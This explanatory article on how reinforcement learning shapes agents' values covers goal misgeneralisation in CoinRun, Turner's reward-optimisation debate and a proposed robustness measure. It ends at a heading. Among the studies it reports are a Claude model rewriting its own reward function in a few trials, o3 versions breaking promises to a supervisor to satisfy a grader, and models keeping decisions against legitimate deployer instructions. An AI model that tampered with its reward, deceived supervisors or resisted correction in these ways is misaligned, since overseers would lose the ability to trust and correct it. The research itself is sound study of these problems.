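# Robustness of learned values in reinforcement learning agents when training and design vary

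## How reinforcement learning gives an agent values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

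An agent's learned values are its stable dispositions to pursue some outcomes over others, and value formation is the process by which training produces them. A trained agent eventually meets situations that its training did not settle. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a red cross in many mazes, and is then put in new mazes that each contain a red ring and a black cross. It may wander, but if it heads for the cross nearly every time, it has such a disposition. Developers shape learned values indirectly, by choosing the reward, environments, network and order of training stages. The random seed also has an effect, because it sets the network's starting point and much of what the agent goes on to experience. Value formation is robust to the extent that the intended values still form when these details vary. This depends on what training changes in an agent and what it leaves undetermined.

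### Policies, episodes and rewards

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a maze, a video game, or a computer with files and a test suite. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. It is now usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Training changes the network's parameters, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

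Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a small maze task. Each episode puts the agent in a new maze of eight by eight cells that contains a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent observes an image of the maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the object yields a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other move yields −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the object. The training process computes these rewards and uses them to update the policy, but the image the agent observes does not include them.

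Most of the experiments on learned values use some form of policy-gradient training. In REINFORCE, an early and simple version, the agent plays an episode with its current policy while the training program records each situation $s_k$, each action $a_k$ and each reward. For every step $k$ the program then adds up the rewards from that step to the end, counting distant ones for a little less. This sum is the return, $G_k$. Finally it changes the parameters $\theta$ by the rule that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as

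$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \sum_{k} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the agent took, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes that action more probable. A positive return moves them in this direction, and, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a negative return moves them the opposite way, so that the action becomes less likely in that situation.

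In a toy example, a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and two actions, left and right, and the probability of going right is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, both actions have probability 0.5. The agent goes right and the return is 1. The gradient of the log-probability of going right is 0.5 at that point, so a step size of 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability of going right to about 0.62. A second move to the right with the same return raises that probability to about 0.71. If the first return had been −1, the probability would have fallen to about 0.38.

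The formula includes the action and the return, but not the reason the reward arrived. If going right brings the agent to both a coin and a wall, the update is the same whichever of the two the designer had in mind. The formula also gives only a local direction. It does not guarantee the best possible policy, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, so the final policy can depend on where training began and which episodes came up along the way.

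### Reward, value function and learned values

In reinforcement learning, "value" has an established technical meaning that differs from the everyday one. A value function estimates the future reward to expect from a given situation. In the maze above, ignoring the discount, an agent one move from the cross can expect +1, while an agent ten moves away can expect nine penalties of −0.1 and then the +1, for a total of 0.1. Many algorithms train a network, called the critic, to make these estimates, and use them to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The policy is then called the actor.

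Reward, the value function and learned values are three different things. The reward is a number that the training process computes for behaviour, and the value function is a forecast of that number. Learned values are a pattern in the trained policy's choices, which can be identified only by watching what the agent does when several outcomes are available. In training, all three usually seem to be directed at the same object, but in an experiment with a simple video game, each was directed at a different one.

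### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that tests whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles between them kills the character. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

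In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO, a common actor-critic method, to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game. The coin gave a reward of 10 and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped gaps competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across several random seeds.

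During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned exactly the same reward on every level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Which one the agent learned depended on the network and the training algorithm, and it learned to go right, apparently because that was easier.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that moves or jumps rightward at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They report only one trained agent, and their scoring differs from that of the original experiment. Langosco and colleagues found that their own agents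 missed the real coin somewhat less often than a coin they could not see, so the real coin may still have slightly influenced their behaviour.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000), the resulting agents went to it far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. The reward function stayed the same, so a small change in the environments was enough to change the learned values. The score on the original levels would have given little sign of this change.

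In the same experiment, the reward was for the coin, but the critic's estimates of future reward peaked at the end wall and the actor learned to move right. Averaged over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so a policy in line with the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it.

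The CoinRun experiment, which used a small network in an old game, is part of the history of the subject. It gave a first clear demonstration of something that had until then been supported mostly by argument.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues took the term "goal misgeneralisation" from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent shows it when, in new situations, it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, although the two goals coincided well enough in training. An agent that gets stuck in a corner when the scenery changes has instead lost a capability, which is a different and often less harmful failure. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, or that a little tuning could bring out that capability. The fault does not lie in the reward, unlike in specification gaming,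 where the agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward the designer wrote.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The first is a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal, and the second is a mixture of simple rules that map what the agent observes to an action. If the first makes the path more probable and the reward is still low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid, with constructed paths, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong goal came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a path typical of lost capability. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, as they concede, so most claims of goal misgeneralisation rest on a plausible description of the goal the agent seems to pursue.

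The problem seen in CoinRun can arise even when two goals don't coincide perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples (+1 each) while monsters chased it (−1 per collision). Shields gave protection but no reward. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields in 200-step episodes long after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Its training contained enough information to tell apples from shields, since only apples earned reward, but a strong preference for shields had been good enough in the short episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

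### Reward is not the optimization target

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, disputes the assumption that a capable agent trained on a reward will end up trying to get that reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents whose primary aim is their own reward signal. He also argues that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, which "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Many textbooks instead treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is.

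Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, such as picking up rubbish on seeing it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it still has no evident motive to seize the button, because nothing in its history has strengthened a habit of acting for the button's sake. A reader may object that thoughts about reward could have been present early on and grown stronger with each success. Turner replies that, by the same reasoning, one could expect a robot trained in a blue room to end up pursuing blue walls.

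Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms arrive at the policy with the highest reward. They assume, among other things, that the agent explores thoroughly, but Turner answers that a real-world agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training selects for agents that pursue reward. The essay's scope is narrower than its title suggests, since a note of September 2023 restricts it to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. The restriction matters because, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern had objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

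The CoinRun and shield-gathering agents support the more modest half of Turner's case. Reward shaped both agents, but neither ended up with the rewarded thing as its overriding goal. Language models have a notion of a reward process, but a network that sees only the pixels of a simple game has little chance to form one, so these two agents cannot test Turner's prediction about reward itself.

### Language models

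Developers train today's language-model agents in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to a model of human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Brown and Young note that developers explicitly intend some of these stages to shape the values the system will act on. Saying that such a system has values means that its behaviour follows a stable pattern of choices across situations, including ones that training did not settle. Shah and colleagues define goals in this way, without requiring an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Brown and Young measure preference by counting how often an agent reaches each of two objects first. Claims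 about values in this behavioural sense do not depend on whether the system has conscious experience.

Pretraining complicates Turner's argument, as he has acknowledged. He had doubted that agents would come to seek reward, partly because they would not know about reward early enough for training to reinforce pursuing it. In a later review, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws that reason, since language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude the chance to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

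The newest test points the other way, at least in part. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the program that scores the model's answers) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in the run, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe that it rewarded honesty.

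The 9% figure bears most closely on Turner's definition because the model mostly gave up the task when honesty was rewarded. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient, which may explain some of the drop. Their measure also does not distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, so the result does not refute Turner's claim about what agents "intrinsically" value. But a version from earlier in the same run broke the promise in 40% and 24% of cases, a far smaller gap, so on this task, at least, the model became more sensitive to the grader during training.

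## A definition of robust value formation

The robustness of value formation can be defined as the probability that training produces an agent with the values the designer intended when details of the training pipeline vary in a stated way. The definition specifies the variation because value formation can be robust to some changes and not others. In CoinRun, it held steady when the seed varied but shifted when a few of the training levels changed. The definition also refers to the designer's intended values because a pipeline that reliably teaches the wrong goal has not succeeded.

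### Building the definition

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that produces an agent. Its design, $d$, consists of the details people choose, such as the architecture, the algorithm, the environments, the reward and the order of stages. Other details differ between runs although nobody chose them for their effect, and we call these the seed, $s$. In a small experiment, $s$ can be a single number. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents that differed only in their random seed. In other settings, $s$ has to cover more. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list hardware and time delays among the factors that can affect how well an agent performs.

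A design $d$ and a seed $s$ yield one agent. To find out what it values, researchers put it in a set of test situations and record its choices, and this record is the agent's value profile, $v(d,s)$. In their maze experiments, Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs that 24 objects can form. Each agent's value profile therefore has 276 entries, and each entry gives the fractions of runs in which the agent reached the first object, the second object, or neither.

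The target set, $T$, contains the profiles that count as success. If the designer wants agents that seek red crosses, $T$ might contain every profile in which the agent reaches the red cross first at least 80% of the time, whatever the other object is. A threshold of 100% would be too strict, because an agent on its way to one object sometimes walks over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by adding an invisible object to their mazes. Their agent stepped on it on the way to its goal in about 20% of episodes, so they treated 80% as a full preference. How wide the target set should be is a separate problem.

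The last ingredient is the perturbation distribution, $D$, which lists the designs and seeds that might occur and gives each a probability. The robustness of value formation is then

$$\rho = \Pr_{(d,s)\sim D}\big[\,v(d,s)\in T\,\big]$$

To estimate $\rho$, one draws a design and a seed from $D$, trains and tests an agent, and checks whether its profile falls in $T$. Over many draws, the share of successes approaches $\rho$.

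This formula is a synthesis, and it does not appear in any of the works it draws on. Its general shape comes from systems biology, where Kitano (2007), in *Towards a theory of biological robustness*, set out to describe how living systems keep working under disturbance. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* gives his measure as

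$$R = \int_{P} \psi(p)\,\zeta(p)\,dp$$

where $\psi(p)$ is the probability of a perturbation $p$, and $\zeta(p)$ measures how well the system performs some function under that perturbation. *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks* applied this measure to gene networks whose function was to oscillate or to settle into either of two stable states. Suppose $\zeta$ is 1 when the function survives and 0 when it does not. The integral then adds up the probabilities of exactly those perturbations that the system survives, which is the probability of survival. Putting a training pipeline in place of the gene network, and "the agent has the intended values" in place of "the network oscillates", gives $\rho$.

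The other parts come from machine learning. The idea of a mapping from a training pipeline to a measured set of preferences comes from Brown and Young. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) treats a pipeline as a source of many possible agents, so that each retraining is a fresh draw. The target set resembles a "contract" as described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which is an explicit statement of how a model should behave that specially designed "stress tests" can prove false.

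Kitano's $\zeta$ can also take values between 0 and 1, so a version of $\rho$ with partial credit would be possible. The all-or-nothing version counts a near miss the same as a disaster, but it prevents an average from hiding a group of failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks with two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored around 0. The usual summary, a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean, did not extend low enough to include those failures. Such lopsided or two-peaked results were common, and only about 32% of the results showed no significant departure from a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood measured scores, but values could well split the same way, with some runs producing agents that chase one object and the rest producing agents that chase another, in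 which case the average would not describe any actual agent.

The definition also needs a rule for agents that have lost their competence. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs produce incompetent agents, and that 72 of the other 80 agents have the intended values. Counting the incompetent agents as failures gives a robustness of 72%, which is the chance that a run produces a working agent with the intended values. Leaving them out gives 90%, which is the chance that a working agent has the intended values. Both figures are legitimate, but the higher one is more informative about value formation, provided that researchers state the share of excluded runs beside it.

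### What a robustness claim leaves open

Ay (2020), in *Ingredients for robustness*, writes that the robustness of a system "always refers to a set of perturbations". For learned values, it depends just as much on the target set $T$ and the test situations. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents, identical except for the seed, to reach a yellow line in a small maze. They then removed the yellow line and offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, though several showed no preference. Given the same agents and tests, this pipeline is fairly robust if the designer wanted agents that seek yellow things, but a near-total failure if the designer wanted agents that seek lines.

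Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. They attribute this to yellow being a mixture of red and green in a computer image, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that relied on the green channel would go for the green line, and agents that relied on the red channel would go for the gem. Whatever the cause, the agents had looked nearly uniform in the test with the red line, so a robustness figure based on that test alone would have missed a difference that already existed between them.

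If $T$ requires an agent to pass every test, adding a test can only lower $\rho$ or leave it unchanged. A high $\rho$ from a short list of tests is therefore weak evidence about how the agents would behave in situations outside the list.

Most experiments vary only the seed, because it is the easiest thing to vary. D'Amour and colleagues studied models that make predictions from images, text and medical records, but not reinforcement learning agents. In every application they examined, models that differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the seed scored equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests. They call these training pipelines underspecified, because the training data and the score do not single out one solution. They also warn that choices made for convenience, such as how to initialise the network or schedule its step size, can determine how a model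 behaves in use. Engineers change such details often, so a $D$ that contains only seeds leaves out much of what will vary in practice.

The right $D$ depends on the purpose. A company that retrains the same system every month with fresh data mostly needs to know how seeds and data order affect the learned values. Someone who wants to predict the values of next year's system, which will have a new reward and an extra training stage, needs a $D$ that puts most of its weight on design changes. A robustness figure computed with the company's $D$ can badly mislead the forecaster.

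### Two invented pipelines

An invented example shows how much the choice of $D$ can change the answer. Each figure is the percentage of a pipeline's runs that produce an agent with the intended values.

| What varies | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 97% | 90% |
| Order of training stages | 60% | 85% |
| Reward | 20% | 70% |

If $D$ contains only seeds, A is better, by 97% to 90%. Now suppose that 80% of future runs will differ only in the seed, 15% in the order of stages and 5% in the reward. Robustness is the weighted average of the three rows. For A it is

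$$0.8 \times 97 + 0.15 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 20 = 87.6\%$$

and for B it is

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.15 \times 85 + 0.05 \times 70 = 88.25\%$$

so the two are practically level. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which might suit a field where designs change quickly, A falls to 51.4% and B only to 80%.

Pipeline A leads B by seven points when the seed changes but trails it by fifty when the reward changes. If only seeds and rewards vary, A stays ahead as long as the reward changes in fewer than about 12% of runs. An experimenter who tested both pipelines on a hundred seeds each would probably choose A, and couldn't tell from those results that the choice might be wrong.

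The average requires weights, and often nobody has good grounds for choosing them. An alternative is to report the worst case, the lowest figure over all the kinds of change considered. By that standard B is clearly better, at 70% against A's 20%. But the worst case depends heavily on which changes are included. If a reward that is pure noise is added, both pipelines will score near zero, and the result will be useless for judging either. Taking the worst case over individual runs doesn't make sense either, because a pipeline that fails once in a thousand runs would get the same score as one that always fails. The average is the better summary when a developer can defend the weights. Otherwise, the separate rows of the table are more informative than any single number, and the lowest row deserves the most attention.

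### Interventional robustness

The published measure closest to $\rho$ is interventional robustness, which Avery and colleagues developed to find out how much of an agent's behaviour depends on incidental details of its training. They define a generic pipeline as an algorithm, a network architecture and an environment, with incidental details such as the seed left open. A pipeline instance specifies those details too, so running it twice produces exactly the same policy. A generic pipeline is therefore a probability distribution over policies. In the notation above, it corresponds to a $D$ in which $d$ stays fixed and only $s$ varies.

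An intervention is a direct change to the state of the game, such as removing one of the shields that the player hides behind in *Space Invaders*. Agents that have memorised a sequence of moves may behave alike in familiar states but quite differently after such a change.

1. Train a group of agents from the same generic pipeline, plus one extra agent.
2. Let the extra agent play, and pick states at random from its game.
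3. Apply each intervention to each of these states.
4. Give every altered state to every agent in the group, and record the action it takes.
5. Compute a score, $R$, for how similar the actions are.

The score uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. For $N$ agents whose action probabilities in a given state are $P_1, \dots, P_N$,

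$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 N}, \qquad \mathrm{JSD} = H\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} P_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} H(P_i)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has zero entropy, so for such agents the second term is zero and the divergence is the entropy of the shares of agents taking each action.

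If four such agents all go left, the entropy is 0 and $R = 1$. If two go left and two go right, the entropy is 1 bit, so $R = 1 - 1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$. If each agent takes a different action, the entropy is 2 bits and $R = 0$. A split of three against one gives an $R$ of about 0.59.

The score $R$ can reach 0 only if there are at least as many actions as agents. With ten agents and four actions, even the most even split (3, 3, 2 and 2) gives an $R$ of about 0.41, so scores from games with different numbers of actions are not directly comparable. The score also does not separate disagreement between agents from randomness within each agent. For policies that choose at random, the algorithm draws one action from each agent, computes the score, and averages over 30 such draws. Two agents with identical policies that choose left or right with equal probability will match half the time, so their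 average $R$ is only 0.5. This randomness may lower the scores of algorithms such as PPO, whose policies are normally random to some degree.

Avery and colleagues applied the measure to eight algorithms in three Atari games. For each algorithm and game, they compared ten agents on 30 states taken from an eleventh agent's play. They designed 88 interventions for *Space Invaders*, 70 for *Amidar* (a maze game similar to Pac-Man) and 39 for *Breakout*. The table shows the average $R$ in the altered states for five of the algorithms, after 50,000 and 10 million frames of training. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and Rainbow is an improved version of it. VQN and VSARSA are simpler methods that also learn such estimates.

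| Algorithm | *Space Invaders* | *Amidar* | *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.999 → 0.358 | 0.999 → 0.582 | 0.999 → 0.617 |
| Rainbow | 0.350 → 0.636 | 0.233 → 0.368 | 0.470 → 0.495 |
| PPO | 0.354 → 0.324 | 0.334 → 0.267 | 0.507 → 0.509 |
| VQN | 0.444 → 0.937 | 0.264 → 0.998 | 0.537 → 0.680 |
| VSARSA | 0.264 → 0.775 | 0.121 → 0.999 | 0.429 → 0.999 |

High game scores did not go with high $R$. VQN and VSARSA played poorly throughout, yet after full training their agents agreed more than those of any other algorithm. Rainbow played well and had fairly high agreement in *Space Invaders*, but in *Amidar*, where it scored best of all, its $R$ was only 0.368. In general, agents trained with the best-scoring algorithms agreed less than those trained with middling ones.

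DQN's $R$ scores were near-perfect after 50,000 frames because the agents had learned almost nothing and kept repeating the same default action. As they learned to play, their actions diverged and $R$ dropped.

The agreement score depends on the test situations here too, and the interventions did not always reduce it. The fully trained DQN agents agreed less in the altered states of *Space Invaders* than in the original ones (0.358 against 0.465), but more in the altered states of *Amidar* (0.582 against 0.332).

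### Agreement and success

$R$ measures agreement between runs, whereas $\rho$ measures success. The formula for $R$ has no target set, so it cannot detect a mistake that all the runs share. For example, ten CoinRun agents that all run past the coin to the end wall could get a high $R$, but if the designer wanted them to get the coin, the robustness of value formation would be close to zero.

$R$ can also be low when all the agents have the same goal. In an open grid, for example, a red cross might be three squares to the right of the agent and three squares down. Half of the 20 shortest routes to it begin with a move to the right and half with a move down. If two of four agents start right and two start down, $R$ is 0.5 in that state, even though all four take a shortest route to the cross. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that agents could share a strategy while differing in their individual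 actions, but they consider this implausible because the strategies would probably differ in subtle ways as well. They leave the matter to future work. Their argument may hold for fast arcade games, where a small difference in timing can change the plan. It is less convincing for goals, since agents can usually reach the same destination by many equally good paths.

Comparing the objects that agents reach first, instead of the actions they take, would fix this second defect. In the grid above, all four agents reach the cross, so the score becomes 1. The shared-mistake problem remains, because without a target set, agreement cannot show that the values are the intended ones.

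High robustness does imply that most pairs of agents agree at least as far as the target set requires. If $\rho$ is 0.9, for example, two independent runs will both land in the target set with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The agents may still differ in any way the target set allows.

Measuring whether models agree, as well as whether they succeed, helps to explain why a pipeline fails. According to D'Amour and colleagues, identically trained models should all show the same defect if the training data push them towards the same unwanted solution, but their defects will vary from run to run if the data leave several solutions open. The CoinRun agents seem to share a defect, so retraining with another seed would be unlikely to help. The maze agents split over the green line, so a new seed might well produce a different preference.

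### The number of runs

Training an agent is expensive, so most studies rest on a small number of runs, and rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a pipeline fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

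With 30 runs and no failures, $p$ is 9.5%, so the result is compatible with a pipeline that fails almost one time in ten. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting operations without complications estimate this limit as roughly $3/n$ when they have more than about 30 cases.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95%) |
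|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A small sample of training runs can miss rare but very poor results. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN on a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs will include none of these about 60% of the time, and a researcher who got such a sample would conclude that the algorithm was better and more consistent than it is. A sample of thirty runs would still include none about 20% of the time.

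Common ways of reporting results make the problem worse. Error bars usually show how precisely a study has estimated the average, so they shrink towards zero as runs are added, however much the runs differ. Some researchers also drop the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging, which removes the runs that matter most for a study of values. Patterson and colleagues object that this discards the failures, which in their experiments included a small group of agents that had learned to jump straight off a cliff in every episode.

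Some oddities are rarer than these. In another batch, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 maze agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed. Exactly one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true rate is one in 512, a study with 30 runs has about a 94% chance of producing no such agent.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent draws from the stated $D$. Thirty seeds of one design therefore count as thirty draws when the claim is about that design, but as only one when it is about designs in general. Sampling directly from $D$ can also leave gaps. In the invented example where 5% of runs had a changed reward, a sample of 30 would contain no such run about one time in five. Training a fixed number of agents under each kind of change and then combining the results using the weights is safer. Even then, confirming that 88.25% is better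 than 87.6% would take more than ten thousand runs of each pipeline.

Test noise adds to the uncertainty. If an agent's true preference for the red cross is close to the 80% threshold, 100 test episodes may put it on either side. Testing the same agent twice shows how much of the spread is test noise. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) did this for a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained as an agent by reinforcement learning. It compared three nearly identical training runs, one of which used a different learning rate. Their average scores differed by only about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and about 2.0 on another, and most of the variation on individual benchmarks appeared to be test noise. This is reassuring about the scores, but the comparison did not cover the models' values. Even if it had found the intended values in all three runs, that result would still have been compatible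 with a failure rate of up to 63%.

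## What robust value formation is not

Researchers use "robust" for several other properties of trained agents, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one of them for evidence about value formation. An agent may keep its score under disturbance, keep its values through later training, learn from a reward model that could train other agents just as well, or have values that differ harmlessly from the intended ones. Any of these can be true of a pipeline that rarely produces the intended values, and a pipeline that nearly always produces them may lack any of these properties.

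### Robust performance

In much of the reinforcement learning literature, a robust agent is one whose score holds up when something disturbs its observations or its surroundings. The usual way to get such an agent is adversarial training, which Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out to improve. An adversary perturbs what the agent sees, or how the environment responds, so as to make the return as low as possible within a fixed limit. The algorithm looks for the policy that does best under the worst such attack. In simplified notation,

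$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{B}}\ J(\pi, \xi)$$

where $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\xi$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of permitted attacks. Researchers can test a single finished policy against many attacks. To measure the robustness of value formation they have to train many agents.

The CoinRun agents coped well with new levels but had learned the wrong goal. Other agents could have the opposite problem. Suppose 100 training runs all produce maze agents that seek the red cross, as intended, but a little noise in the image makes every one of them stand still. The intended values formed in every run, but the agents' performance is fragile.

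Adversarial training can also change what an agent does when nobody is attacking it. Schott and colleagues give an example in a small grid with one rewarded goal cell and several cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. They calculated the best policies from a full description of the grid. The ordinary policy goes to the goal, but the classical robust policy, calculated for fairly strong attacks, avoids the path to it. Someone inferring this agent's values from its choices would conclude that it cares more about safety than about the goal. When Schott and colleagues restricted the attacks so that the agent could always achieve part of the normal return, the robust policy reached the goal again. Adding adversarial training is therefore a design change, and the developer has to check the learned values again afterward.

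### Persistence

Persistence is the probability that an agent with the intended values still has them after further training. Suppose pipeline P produces the intended values in 60% of runs, and 95% of those agents keep them through a later round of training. Pipeline Q produces them in 95% of runs, but only 60% of those agents keep them. If later training never gives the intended values to an agent that lacks them, both pipelines deliver them 57% of the time. But if a developer can test the agents and discard the failures before the later round, 95% of P's remaining agents will end up with the intended values, compared with 60% of Q's.

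In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found something like P in language models. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They fine-tuned the same base model, Llama-3-3B, on two popular sets of example answers. With WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, it rose by only 1 point while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15, so a designer who wanted neutral answers would have succeeded only with WildChat.

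The next stage was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect on the models' values as minimal. This slightly understates the effect, since one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, but most of the shifts were much smaller. They attribute the stability to the data, because the better and worse answers in standard preference sets express nearly the same values. When they built a set in which those values clearly differed, preference optimisation reshaped the models' values. Persistence therefore has to be judged over a stated range of later training, just as robustness is judged over $D$.

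Values can also form reliably and then be lost in later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that additional fine-tuning rapidly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts far better. A developer could therefore get the intended values in every fine-tuning run and still lose them when a customer adapts the model. Ji and colleagues attribute the erasure to elasticity, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises as the model's tendency to revert towards its pretraining data because there is so much less alignment data.

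The effect isn't universal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports no sign of elasticity when models were trained further on harmless data. Erasure may also be incomplete. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model whose safety behaviour has weakened relearns it substantially faster than it first learned it.

Some training seems to make learned traits more persistent. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then trained this model and a baseline to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The baseline's scores on alignment tests fell further. The error bars in their main comparisons reflect variation between samples, not between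 training runs, so the result is little evidence of how reliably repeating the training would instil the same traits.

Persistent values are desirable only when they are the intended ones. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky" because fine-tuning can undo safety behaviour, yet some of a model's decisions stay the same even when the company deploying it gives a legitimate instruction to change them.

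The distinction between formation and persistence depends on where the pipeline ends. If a developer counts a later round of fine-tuning as part of the pipeline, losing values in that round is a failure of formation.

### Reward models that train only one agent

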